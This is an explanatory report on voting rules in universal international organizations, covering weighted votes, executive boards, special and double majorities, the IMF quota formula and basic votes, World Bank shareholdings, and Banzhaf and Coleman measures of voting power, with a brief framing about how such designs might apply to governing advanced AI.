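# Weighted voting, executive boards and double majorities in universal international organizations, and whether they could fit AI

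## Equal states, unequal capability: the problem and the main designs

A universal international organization is one that any state, or nearly any, may join. Examples include the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The members are legally equal but differ widely in population, wealth and technology, so the founders have to decide how much the voting rules should reflect those differences.

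Many organizations ignore differences in capability and give each state one vote. Others give more say to members that are rich or technically advanced, or that fund the organization. They may weight votes by a formula, reserve seats for these members on a small board, set a voting threshold so high that a single large member can block a decision, or require separate majorities in two groups of members.

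Under one state, one vote, many states can outvote the few whose cooperation is indispensable, and those few can then refuse to take part. In 1966 the developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to set up the UN Capital Development Fund, a lending facility that they would control. The rich countries withheld their money, and the fund failed in that form. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, gives the proposed voting structure as one cause. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) argues more generally that large states with too few votes may reduce their participation or work behind the scenes to undo the group's decisions. The US Congress acted openly in 1985 with the Kassebaum Amendment, which withheld part of the American contribution to the UN until the organization weighted its budget votes by members' financial contributions.

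A club limited to capable states avoids these problems. The OECD, whose 38 members are developed countries, decides by unanimity and still moves quickly on policy because its members mostly agree, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note. But states outside the club have no voice, which also has practical drawbacks. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, argue that cooperation tends to be less effective and less legitimate when weaker states have not joined it willingly. The founders of the African Development Bank instead excluded developed countries, to escape their influence, and the bank then had trouble raising private capital. Zamora reports that in 1973 it set up a separate fund that included developed countries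 and split the 2,000 votes evenly between the African side and the donors.

Advanced AI raises the same question, because a few private companies in two or three countries build the most capable systems, and those systems affect every country. An organization open to all states would have to keep those two or three as members and still give the rest a reason to belong.

Fairness alone would not produce the unequal votes these organizations have. In 1945 the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the great powers' veto in the UN Security Council by arguing that, with one vote per state, a citizen of Iceland would have the voting power of 1,120 Americans. But Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, points out that if population were the basis, India, Indonesia and Brazil should have received more than Britain or France. Zamora says that philosophical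 values do not explain why a wealthier or more productive state should outvote an equally populous one. Governments accepted such distinctions because they gradually concluded that international organizations would not work without them.

### Assembly, board and secretariat

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, count a body as an intergovernmental organization only if it has at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings of the whole membership. The whole membership meets as the assembly, which sets the general direction. Because the assembly usually meets rarely, a smaller executive board takes most operational decisions between its meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, which prepares and carries out decisions but has no vote.

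The same name can refer to different organs in different organizations. The IMF's Board of Governors is its assembly, which includes every member, while the IAEA's Board of Governors is a 35-seat executive board and its assembly is called the General Conference. An organization can also treat its members as equals in one organ and not in another. At the IAEA, each state has one vote in the General Conference, but some board seats are reserved for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

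What a vote can do matters just as much, because powerful states accept equal votes more readily where those votes decide little. A binding decision legally obliges every member, including those that voted against it, while governments are free to ignore a recommendation. The UN Security Council can bind all UN members on matters of security. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, mostly recommends, and according to Forethought, the powerful states arranged this because they expected to lose votes there. Western governments likewise joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite its equal votes. It was mostly a forum for negotiation, and a member could easily leave. A 1971 study of 80 governmental organizations, which Zamora cites, found that bodies that decide issues vital to their members are the most likely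 to have weighted votes and high thresholds.

### Three families of voting rule

Blake and Payton sort voting rules by how equal the votes are and how easily one state can block a decision. Under unanimity, every state has an equal vote and a veto. Under equal-vote majority, votes are still equal, but a state needs allies to block a decision. The threshold may be a simple majority or higher, such as two-thirds. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, and the power to block is also unequal.

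International bodies first decided by unanimity, following the doctrine that nobody may bind a sovereign state without its consent. The international technical unions of the nineteenth century began to decide by majority, because unanimity was impractical and governments worried less about being outvoted on narrow tasks. Weighted voting also predates the IMF. Zamora traces it to the founding in 1804 of a commission for shipping on the Rhine, whose members chose their chief inspector by weighted vote. The International Institute of Agriculture later let each state choose its class of contribution, which determined its number of votes.

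In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) examine what a founder gains and loses by changing the voting threshold. A higher threshold raises what they call decision costs, because decisions are harder to reach. It also lowers what they call exploitation costs, because the others are less likely to override a member at its expense.

Two hypothetical proposals put to ten states illustrate both effects. Under the first, nine states gain 3 each and the tenth loses 5, for a net gain of 22. Majority rule passes it. Under unanimity, the tenth state blocks it unless the others pay it at least 5, and any of the nine winners can also threaten to vote no unless it is paid too. Under the second proposal, six states gain 1 each and the other four lose 3 each, for a net loss of 6. A simple majority passes it, but a two-thirds threshold, which requires seven votes, stops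 it.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had worked out this reasoning for national constitutions. Their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* covers the neglected half, the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Suppose that *k* of *n* members must consent. A member's expected loss from hostile majorities, E(*k*), falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at *k* = *n*, where everyone has a veto. The time and effort needed to reach agreement, D(*k*), rise with *k*. The best threshold is the *k* that minimizes E(*k*) + D(*k*).

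This calculation treats the members as interchangeable, but in these organizations they aren't. If one of the four losers in the second proposal supplies most of the budget, its departure would hurt the others far more than any other member's would. A higher threshold protects that state only if it can find enough allies. Unanimity protects it fully, but gives every other member the same protection. When bauxite producers founded the International Bauxite Association, Australia, the only developed country among them, insisted on unanimity, and the others agreed so that it would join. Unanimity is tolerable with a handful of members but hard to imagine with 190. Weighted voting protects the indispensable state in particular, but leaves small states more exposed than equal votes would.

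Small states can respond by not complying, since no world government enforces an organization's decisions. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* shows with a model that when decisions depend on voluntary compliance, unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of conditions. Before joining, small states can also ask for a right to withdraw. Daßler and colleagues found withdrawal clauses in 41 per cent of founding treaties with unanimity, 57 per cent of those with equal-vote majority and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes.

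Posner and Sykes argue that all existing systems are unsatisfactory because nobody has found a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They propose quadratic voting, in which a member buys votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought, but concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon. The Capital Development Fund fits their diagnosis poorly. The majority in 1966 wanted control of the lending and the states with the money would not give it that control, so the obstacle was not the lack of a better formula.

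### Zamora's list of devices

Zamora collected the ways organizations recognise that their members are unequal. There are four main ways, and most organizations that use one also use at least one other.

The most visible design is to weight the votes. The founders must choose a criterion and decide how steeply votes should rise with it. The IMF and the World Bank weight votes mainly by economic size, but they also give every member an equal number of basic votes, which reduces the advantage of larger economies. Commodity organizations weight votes by exports and imports. Weighted voting is most common where a single measurable criterion bears directly on the organization's main function, according to a textbook by Plano and Riggs that Zamora quotes. Examples of such criteria are capital subscriptions for a bank and tonnage for a coffee agreement. Where no such criterion exists, the weights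 depend on what the negotiators can agree on.

A special majority is a threshold above the ordinary one, and organizations usually reserve it for decisions on amendments, money and membership. When votes are weighted, it can give a single member a veto. For example, under a threshold of 85 per cent, any member with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block a decision. Even when votes are equal, a special majority helps a minority that votes together. The US State Department used to prefer high thresholds with equal votes to complicated weights for many bodies that only make recommendations.

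Concurrent majorities require a proposal to win in several groups at once, or in two groups for a double majority. The older commodity agreements gave exporters and importers equal vote totals but weighted the votes within each group, so a few large producers or consumers could block a proposal. The fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires majorities among both donors and recipients. Blocs can also hold fixed shares of a single total. When the International Fund for Agricultural Development was founded, developed countries, oil exporters and other developing countries each held 600 votes, a third of the total. The other developing countries had pledged under 1 per cent of the money, about $9 million of roughly $1 billion.

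Selective representation, the remaining device, favors certain states in the allocation of seats on the executive board. The International Labour Organization reserves seats for states "of chief industrial importance", and the IAEA designates board members for their nuclear technology. In other organizations, large shareholders each have their own director while small ones share one, or certain states hold permanent seats. Board members may well have equal votes, in which case a table of votes does not show the inequality.

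The UN Security Council combines these designs. Forethought describes its voting rule as a bargain in which the five permanent members insisted on a veto, and the smaller states insisted on a threshold high enough (now nine votes of fifteen) that the permanent members would need support from several other members. These protections often leave the Council unable to act.

### How common each family is

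Blake and Payton looked for the original voting rules of 334 organizations created between 1944 and 2005 and found them for 266. By Forethought's reading of their table, roughly 45 per cent began with majority voting in which each member had an equal vote, 35 per cent with unanimity and 20 per cent with weighted votes. Nine had no voting rule at the start.

These shares understate inequality because Blake and Payton recorded only the rule that each organization's highest organ uses for ordinary business. Their count therefore omits reserved seats on lower boards and special majorities for amendments.

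In the statistical model, which is more informative than the totals, being a bank or fund raised the predicted probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, being a commodity organization by 30, and having a major power among the founders by 8. For a body with none of these features, the probability stayed between about 2 and 7 per cent at any size, and with more than 40 founders the predicted probability of majority voting with equal votes was over 90 per cent. Half of the organizations started with fewer than ten members, so the estimates for very large bodies rest on far fewer cases. Still, weighted voting has mostly been used in organizations that deal with money or commodities. ITER, the fusion research project established in 2007, is an exception built around an advanced technology. Europe holds about 45 per cent of the votes and six other members hold about 9 per cent each.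 With only seven members, ITER is far from universal.

Blake and Payton counted consensus as unanimity, so their figure for unanimity needs a separate correction. Gould's draft paper *What Consensus?* (2016) coded 219 organizations with consensus as its own category. Consensus was the main rule in 27 per cent of those founded from 1945 to 1989 and in 60 per cent of those founded from 1990 to 2012, and unanimity proper was the least common rule. Consensus essentially means that nobody calls a vote, but organizations differ on how much dissent they allow. In the WTO, one formal objection from a member present prevents consensus, while the International Renewable Energy Agency can declare consensus over the objections of two members.

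In the IMF, consensus means a position that directors with enough votes to pass it would support, so voting weights matter even when nobody votes. Lockwood Payton calls this bargaining in "the shadow of the vote". The Inter-American Development Bank also makes most decisions by consensus. Blake and Payton cite cases there in which backers withdrew loan proposals because they would have lost a formal vote.

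## Votes in proportion to economic size: the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF's mix of basic votes and votes based on economic size dates from the Bretton Woods conference in 1944. Some founders wanted one vote per member and others wanted votes to follow economic size alone. They settled on a compromise that Woodward (2007), in *IMF Voting Reform*, calls "rather unequal".

The IMF converts economic data about each member into votes in four steps. The staff gather the data and put them through a formula, which produces a calculated quota share for each member. Governments then negotiate the actual quotas, and each member's votes follow from its quota by simple arithmetic. The quota also determines how much a member pays in and how much it can ordinarily borrow. The IMF states quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own reserve asset. One SDR was worth $1.30 in late December 2024.

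### From economic data to an agreed quota

Members agreed on the current formula in 2008. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2021), a staff paper, gives it as:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 *Y* + 0.30 *O* + 0.15 *V* + 0.05 *R*)^0.95

Each letter stands for the member's share of the total for all members.

- *Y* is gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over three years. GDP at market exchange rates makes up 60 per cent of it. The other 40 per cent is GDP at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries and so makes their economies look larger.
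- *O* is openness: everything a country pays to and receives from abroad for goods, services, income and transfers, as a yearly average over five years.
- *V* is variability. It measures how far a country's receipts from abroad and its net capital flows swing around their trend over thirteen years.
- *R* is the country's official reserves, mainly foreign currency and gold, averaged over twelve months.

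GDP and reserves indicate how much a member can afford to contribute, while variability is supposed to indicate how likely it is to need a loan. Openness partly indicates both, and also reflects the member's stake in a stable world economy.

Variability is the hardest term in the formula to justify. IMF staff looked repeatedly for a link between it and members' need for loans and found none. According to G20 Brazil's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a note Brazil wrote while chairing the G20 group of large economies, many members wanted to drop the term but could not agree on where its weight should go. Brazil also objected that openness and variability together shift quotas towards open economies, which are mostly developed. Openness counts gross flows, so a component that crosses several borders on its way to the buyer is counted more than once. The formula does not include population.

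The exponent, 0.95, narrows the gaps between members' shares. Suppose the part of the formula inside the brackets comes to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three members. Raised to the power 0.95, these become 0.616, 0.319 and 0.112. They now add up to more than 1, so the staff rescale them to 58.8, 30.5 and 10.7 per cent. The largest member's share falls slightly and the others' shares rise. The effect is stronger between members that are further apart. A member that starts with 2,000 times another's share ends up with about 1,370 times. In staff simulations that also dropped variability from the formula, an exponent of 0.925 raised the calculated shares of at least 104 of the 189 members, while 0.975 raised those of at most 29.

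On data through 2015, the United States had 20.1 per cent of blended GDP, but its calculated quota share under the IMF's formula was only 14.5 per cent. Its actual quota share is 17.4 per cent. If quotas had followed the formula, the United States would have fallen below the 15 per cent of votes it must exceed to block the most important decisions.

IMF staff describe the formula as a guide to setting quotas, not a mechanical rule, and any change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes. Politics shaped the formula from the start. Raymond Mikesell, who wrote the original in 1943, later recalled that the chief American negotiator had told him what quotas it should produce: about $2.9 billion for the United States, half of that for Britain and its colonies, just under the British figure for the Soviet Union and somewhat less for China. When delegates asked where the numbers came from, Mikesell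 gave what he called "a rambling twenty-minute seminar" and did not reveal the formula.

Vote shares still reflect bargaining as well as economic size. In April 2025 Britain and France had exactly 203,003 votes each, a tie that economic data alone would be unlikely to produce. Woodward found the two countries tied in the 2003 quotas as well and attributed this to negotiation, since neither government would accept fewer votes than the other. Governments that wanted to weight votes by AI capability could expect similar bargaining, and they would not have a statistic as well established as GDP to start from.

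### Basic votes, and a worked count

Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus a number of basic votes that is the same for all members. Under the old rule, described in vLex's *What are quotas?*, each member had 250 basic votes.

That number stayed the same for more than sixty years while quotas grew many times over. By Woodward's figures, basic votes fell from 11.3 per cent of all votes at the start to 2.1 per cent by 2007. Each new member brought another 250, far too few to keep pace with quotas. By 2007 the 184 members had 46,000 basic votes among them, out of roughly 2.2 million votes. Because the founders had fixed basic votes as a number instead of as a share of the total, small members lost influence without anyone deciding to reduce it. Members recognized the problem in 1983, but the large shareholders resisted a correction for more than two decades.

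The 2008 reform instead fixed basic votes as a share of all votes. The IMF (2008) presented this as a way to give low-income countries an adequate voice and to protect it in future. Basic votes now make up 5.502 per cent of all votes, according to an IMF (2010) quota table, and each member gets the same whole number of them.

In April 2025 the IMF (2025) counted 5,041,052 votes in total. Basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of that, about 277,359, and dividing them equally among 191 members gives each 1,452. The United States has a quota of SDR 82,994.2 million, according to the IMF, which gives it another 829,942 votes. Its total is therefore 831,394, or 16.49 per cent of all votes. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has the fewest votes of any member. Its quota of SDR 2.5 million adds 25 votes to its basic votes, for a total of 1,477.

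Basic votes therefore supply 98 per cent of Tuvalu's votes and less than 0.2 per cent of the American ones. The American quota is about 33,000 times as large as Tuvalu's, but the United States has only 563 times as many votes. Under the old rule of 250 basic votes each, it would have about 3,000 times as many. The new rule greatly increases Tuvalu's share in relative terms, but Tuvalu still has only 0.03 per cent of the total. The change lowers the American share by about three-quarters of a percentage point, which is too little to endanger the American veto.

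Basic votes are now a fixed share of total votes, so they rise whenever quotas do. In December 2023 the IMF's assembly proposed a 50 per cent increase in every quota, according to a later IMF paper. That would also raise basic votes by half, to about 2,178 per member, and leave each member's share of the votes practically unchanged. Members' consents were still incomplete in May 2026, when the executive board moved the deadline to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

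### Directors and their constituencies

Tuvalu can use its 1,477 votes in the assembly, where every member has a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. But the assembly normally meets once a year and may delegate all but certain reserved powers to the executive board, according to the IMF. The board has 25 directors and usually meets several times a week. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia each have their own director. The other 18 directors represent groups of countries, called constituencies. A director must cast all of a constituency's votes as one block, even if its members disagree.

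Tuvalu belongs to a constituency of 15 countries with 190,379 votes. South Korea has 87,279 of these and Australia 67,176. Together they hold 81 per cent, so the other thirteen cannot outvote them if they agree. If they disagree, the small members may matter, because South Korea is fewer than 8,000 votes short of a majority within the group. New Zealand alone, or several of the island states together, could provide those votes.

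Jamaica is worse placed because it shares a constituency with Canada, Ireland and nine other countries, and Canada has 66 per cent of the votes. If the group settled its position by weighted vote, the director would cast all its votes for Canada's position even if the other eleven members opposed it. Italy, Brazil, India and Russia also have majorities in their constituencies. In April 2025, 30 countries were in a constituency where another member held more than half of the votes. Leech and Leech, whom Woodward cites, had earlier calculated that voting as a block left 41 members with no power.

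These counts rest on the assumption that constituencies vote internally, but their practices vary a lot. The Nordic and Baltic countries give their director instructions, while other groups consult only occasionally and informally. Legally, directors are IMF officials and need not follow the instructions of the countries that elected them. Those countries also have no right to remove a director before the term ends, so a small member has little formal control. If Tuvalu persuades its director, however, 190,379 votes support its position rather than its own 1,477.

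Directors of large constituencies also have a great deal of work. Ethiopia shares a director with 16 other African countries, which between them have 1.40 per cent of the votes, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Many countries in such constituencies borrow from the IMF, and a study quoted by Woodward found that directors with 20 or more countries could barely keep up with their members' business, let alone general policy.

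The IMF has since added a 25th seat to strengthen the presence of sub-Saharan Africa. This adds another African director and spreads the work, but it brings no extra votes. Three directors now represent 45 African countries and together cast 233,387 votes, fewer than the 267,796 cast by the German director.

### Which decisions need which majority

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, IMF loans and many policy decisions pass by simple majority, while major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent of the votes. The table gives the main cases.

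| Threshold | Decisions | Share of votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | Loans and most policy decisions | Half of the votes cast |
| 70 per cent | Investment decisions | More than 30 per cent |
| 85 per cent | Changes in quotas, amendments to the IMF's founding treaty | More than 15 per cent |

Amendments also need the consent of three-fifths of the members, regardless of how many votes each holds. In 2007, Woodward counted 18 areas where the 85 per cent threshold applied. Members have used special-majority requirements to block quota increases, new allocations of SDRs and sales of the IMF's gold, according to a study by Ariel Buira that Woodward quotes. Buira adds that the high thresholds discourage members from even discussing difficult issues.

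The United States alone can block any decision that requires 85 per cent of the votes, because all the other members together have only 83.51 per cent. Japan, China and Germany could also block such a decision together, with 17.5 per cent. The 45 African countries in the three constituencies have 4.6 per cent, so they would need the support of members with more than twice their own votes. To block a decision that requires 70 per cent, the United States would need partners such as Japan, Germany and France.

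The United States can block any change to IMF quotas on its own, and therefore any redistribution of votes that would take away its veto. It cannot block a loan without allies, because loans need only a simple majority, although its influence in building a consensus may give it more power than its votes alone. Some accounts make the veto sound broader than it is. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance*, a guide by a campaign group that monitors the two institutions, says that votes on substantive issues need 85 per cent, a category that would surely include loans.

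### Four sets of votes at the World Bank

The World Bank is four organizations, each with its own shareholding, and votes come mainly from a member's share of the capital or its contributions. Like the IMF, the bank adds basic votes or something similar, has 25 directors and does not let a director split their votes. But thresholds and vote shares differ among the four organizations. The next table combines the American vote shares on the World Bank's *United States* page, which date from between June 2025 and April 2026, with the thresholds Forethought lists for amending each organization's founding treaty.

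| Organization | What it does | American share of votes | Votes needed to amend | Can the US block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) | Lends to middle-income countries | 16.05% | 85% | Yes |
| International Finance Corporation (IFC) | Invests in private companies in developing countries | 16.96% | 85% | Yes |
| International Development Association (IDA) | Gives grants and interest-free loans to the poorest countries | 9.56% | 80% | No |
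| Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) | Insures foreign investors against non-commercial risks | 14.81% | Two-thirds | No |

Where the United States has a veto, the decisions it covers vary by institution. A capital increase needs 85 per cent of the votes at the IFC, so the United States can block it alone. At the IBRD a capital increase needs only 75 per cent, so the United States would need the support of members with about another 9 per cent of the votes to block it. Adding directors to the IBRD's board takes 80 per cent, so the United States cannot block that alone either.

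The IBRD has had its own shareholding formula since 2018. GDP counts for 80 per cent and contributions to the IDA for 20 per cent, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025). A government that gives more to the IDA, the part of the bank that funds the poorest countries, therefore has a stronger claim to votes in the IBRD. IMF members have discussed counting voluntary contributions too, but several strongly opposed it. At the bank, as at the IMF, the formula has not settled how votes are distributed. Vestergaarde and Wade, who interviewed directors and staff, found that technical proposals for redistributing votes repeatedly met American resistance to a meaningful increase for China.

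Unlike the other institutions, the guarantee agency gives developed and developing countries equal vote totals, by adding parity votes to the votes members receive for their shares. If each group has half of the votes, a group that votes as one block still needs a third of the other group's votes to reach a two-thirds threshold. For amendments and some other decisions, the supporters must also hold at least 55 per cent of the shares. The countries that contributed most of the capital therefore gave up their majority of the votes but kept a separate check through their shares.

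### Whether money should buy votes

In 2007, Blomberg and Broz gave an economic argument for tying votes to contributions. According to a summary in Petróczy's *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), they model the IMF as an insurance scheme in which rich creditors pay to support poor borrowers. In the model, creditors are willing to contribute more if this gives them more control over the IMF's policies.

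If each IMF member had one vote, the United States would supply 17.4 per cent of the quota money but have 0.5 per cent of the votes. The many countries that expect to borrow could then outvote it on how much to lend and on what terms. Creditors who foresaw this would pay in less, or nothing, as happened with the UN Capital Development Fund.

The argument is stronger for setting up a lender than for later contributions. Members also lend to the IMF outside their quotas, through the New Arrangements to Borrow, and get no votes for it. When the United States saw no need for a quota increase in the review that ended in 2020, the IMF expanded this borrowing instead. Governments will evidently provide some money without extra votes, though those with large quotas already have considerable control.

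A member willing to pay more still needs approval by 85 per cent of the vote to get a larger quota and the votes that come with it, so the United States can prevent a rising economy from buying influence. The link between votes and contributions can also weaken over time. An analysis that Forethought quotes argues that ownership of the World Bank closely matched financial contributions at its founding, but that some major shareholders, above all the United States, now have influence out of proportion to what they pay.

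Critics of weighted voting reply that borrowers bear the consequences. A creditor may lose money on a bad loan, but the borrowing country has to live with the conditions attached to it. Woodward argues that the voting structure matters so much to developing countries because developed countries' dominance shapes these conditions. Borrowers have little say in the IMF. Its tables show that the 48 countries that drew money from it in the year to April 2025 together have about 5.9 per cent of the votes, less than Japan's 6.1 per cent.

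Creditors could answer that those 48 countries should not decide the terms because they have an obvious interest in making them easier. But the Bretton Woods Project reports that some critics have long called for creditors and borrowers to have equal shares of the votes, which would put neither side in charge because each would need some support from the other. Rich countries have accepted equal totals at the guarantee agency, where they keep a check based on capital. However, the agency insures private investors and does not lend to governments, so rich countries probably had less to fear there from being outvoted.

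## Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

When six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1958, they gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had 6 per cent of the votes and no power. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "textbook design failure".

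A small share of the votes can also give a member far more power than its size suggests. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) gives the example of three members with 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes. Under a simple majority, no member can pass a proposal alone and any two can pass one together, so all three have equal power. Voting power here means how often a member's vote can change the result. The IMF uses the same term for a member's share of the votes, so the two are easy to confuse.

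### The Banzhaf index

The most common measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf published in 1965. Lionel Penrose had proposed essentially the same measure in 1946.

To calculate it, start with every possible coalition, meaning every set of members that might vote yes. With *n* members there are 2^*n* coalitions, including the empty one. Keep those with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Count the coalitions to which each member *i* is critical, and call that number η*i*. The index is the member's share of all these counts:

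β*i* = η*i* / (η1 + η2 + … + η*n*)

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20. No member alone has the 51 votes needed to win, and B and C together have only 50, so only three coalitions can win.

| Coalition | Votes | Critical members at a threshold of 51 | Critical members at a threshold of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | 70 | A, C | None (the coalition loses) |
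| A, B and C | 100 | A | A, B |

At a threshold of 51, A is critical three times and B and C once each, so their powers are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has 50% more votes than C but the same power, because each of them can win only with A. At 75, A and B are critical twice each and C never is, so the powers become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, although nobody's votes have changed. At 81, a proposal needs all three members, so each has a third of the power, including C with its 20 votes.

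An absolute version of the index divides η*i* by 2^(*n*−1), the number of ways the other members can vote. It gives the probability that a member's vote decides the result if every other member votes by tossing a coin. For A, this probability is 3/4 at a threshold of 51 and 1/2 at 75.

### The IMF at different thresholds

Petróczy calculated the index for all 191 IMF members at thresholds from 50 to 87 per cent, using their current votes. The number of possible coalitions has 58 digits, too many to list one by one, so programs group them. Kurz, for example, added the members one at a time and kept a running count of how many coalitions had each vote total. An ordinary computer then took less than three seconds to calculate every member's Banzhaf power at a threshold of 85 per cent.

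The next table gives Petróczy's results for some of the members.

| Member | Share of votes | Share of power at 50 per cent | Share of power at 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.90% |
| France and Britain, each | 4.03% | 3.70% | 2.89% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.43% | 2.73% |
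| South Korea | 1.73% | 1.60% | 2.28% |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

At a 50 per cent threshold, the United States has a much larger share of the power than of the votes, at the expense of other members. If 190 countries vote independently, their yes and no votes largely cancel out, and a single block of 16 per cent is usually bigger than the remaining gap. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) found the same pattern in the 1999 distribution of votes. The United States could change the result in 76 per cent of the ways the others might vote, and Japan in 17 per cent. The United States had 2.8 times as many votes as Japan but 4.6 times as much power.

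When a decision requires 85 per cent of the votes, the ranking of members by power almost disappears. The seven largest members have a smaller share of the power than of the votes, and the other 184 have a larger one.

Petróczy then found that power matches votes most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent, depending on how one measures the distance between the two, but the IMF uses neither threshold. Petróczy concludes that governments should negotiate over the threshold as well as the weights, since the threshold is easier to change. This makes sense if power should match the present vote shares, but a government that thinks its own share is too small has less reason to want that.

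Leech kept the thresholds and adjusted the votes instead. In 1999 the United States had 17.55 per cent of the votes. To have the same share of the power, it would need 14 per cent of the votes under a simple majority but almost 70 per cent under an 85 per cent threshold. With that many votes it could pass any simple-majority decision alone, so no single set of votes would work for both kinds of decision.

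Some local governments use several sets of weights. A New York court ruled in 1967 that counties with weighted voting must match each representative's power to population. De Raaij and colleagues describe how Ontario County commissioned separate weights for four voting thresholds. For decisions that need three-quarters of the votes, the calculation gave the town of Victor 26.5 per cent, which would have been enough for a veto. Victor has 14.1 per cent of the population, only slightly more than the next town.

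### Blocking a decision and passing one

Victor's veto and the American 2.90 per cent have the same cause. Only the United States can alone block a decision that needs 85 per cent of the votes, so it seems absurd that the index gives it the same power as Germany.

The Banzhaf index combines the power to pass a proposal with the power to stop one. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) points out that whenever a member could defeat a coalition by leaving it, the same member could rescue that coalition by joining, so each case counts equally towards both powers. Under a high threshold, so few coalitions win that no member has much power to pass anything. Members' remaining power is almost entirely the power to block, and by this method of counting, many members have it. If countries vote at random, a coalition that reaches 85 per cent usually does so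 narrowly, so losing Germany would usually defeat it, just as losing the United States would.

The sociologist James Coleman separated these kinds of power. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, proposed three measures. If *W* is the number of winning coalitions, they are:

- The organization's power to act, *W* / 2^*n*. This is the share of all coalitions that can pass a proposal.
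- A member's power to prevent action, η*i* / *W*. This is the share of winning coalitions that the member could defeat by leaving.
- A member's power to initiate action, η*i* / (2^*n* − *W*). This is the share of losing coalitions that the member could turn into winning ones by joining.

In the three-member example, raising the threshold from 51 to 75 leaves A's power to prevent action at 1, because nothing passes without A at either threshold. But A's power to initiate action falls from 3/5 to 1/3, because A and C can no longer pass a decision without B. B's power to prevent action rises from 1/3 to 1, which is a veto, and its power to initiate action rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The organization's power to act falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

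Leech calculated these measures for the IMF's assembly using the 1999 votes, when the United States had 17.55 per cent of the total and Japan 6.30 per cent.

| Threshold | Coalitions that can pass a proposal | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent | Japan's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% | 12% |
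| 70% | 3% | 99.99% | 3% | 79% | 3% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.001% |

The IMF's power to act, meaning the share of possible coalitions that can pass a proposal, falls steeply even at moderate thresholds. On current votes, Petróczy finds that it is 26.16 per cent at a threshold of 58 per cent and 23.28 per cent at 59. At 85 per cent, Leech puts it at about one coalition in 80,000. Kurz's exact count for early 2016 was about one in 87,000, although the American share of the votes was temporarily 23 per cent because many members had not yet paid for their quota increases.

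This is also why the index can mislead when it is normalized into shares. At the 85 per cent threshold, the American share of power falls to 2.90 per cent, but the total power being shared also falls almost to zero. On Leech's figures, the absolute probability that the American vote decides the result falls from 76 per cent to about one in 40,000. According to Holler and Napel (2004), the voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover called the normalized index "seriously flawed" because it violates some basic principles that the absolute version satisfies.

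In the negotiations that created the IMF, the Americans wanted a threshold of 80 per cent for major decisions, which would give them a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, warned in 1943 that the rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them, since small groups of other countries could block American proposals too. Leech believes the figures prove Keynes right, and advises the United States to support simple majorities for all decisions if it wants more influence. But a government that is satisfied with the present distribution of votes may well give up a great deal of power to initiate changes in order to keep its veto.

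The figures also exaggerate how hard it is to reach 85 per cent, because they are based on random voting, while governments negotiate until a proposal has enough support. In 2023 they proposed a 50 per cent increase in quotas, which was subject to this threshold. Japan had no veto, although its power to prevent action, 99.8 per cent, looks practically the same as one. If every other member had supported a proposal in 1999, it would have passed with 93.7 per cent of the votes whatever Japan did, whereas the United States alone could have stopped it. Coleman's measures separate blocking from passing, but because they still rely on random voting, they show little of the difference between a member that can always block and one that needs other members' votes to do so.

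De Raaij and colleagues propose setting each member's probability of voting yes equal to the threshold, so at a threshold of 85 per cent each member has an 85 per cent chance of supporting the proposal. Close votes then become common, and a member's power stays much nearer to its share of the votes. They report that this removes the distortion in the IMF.

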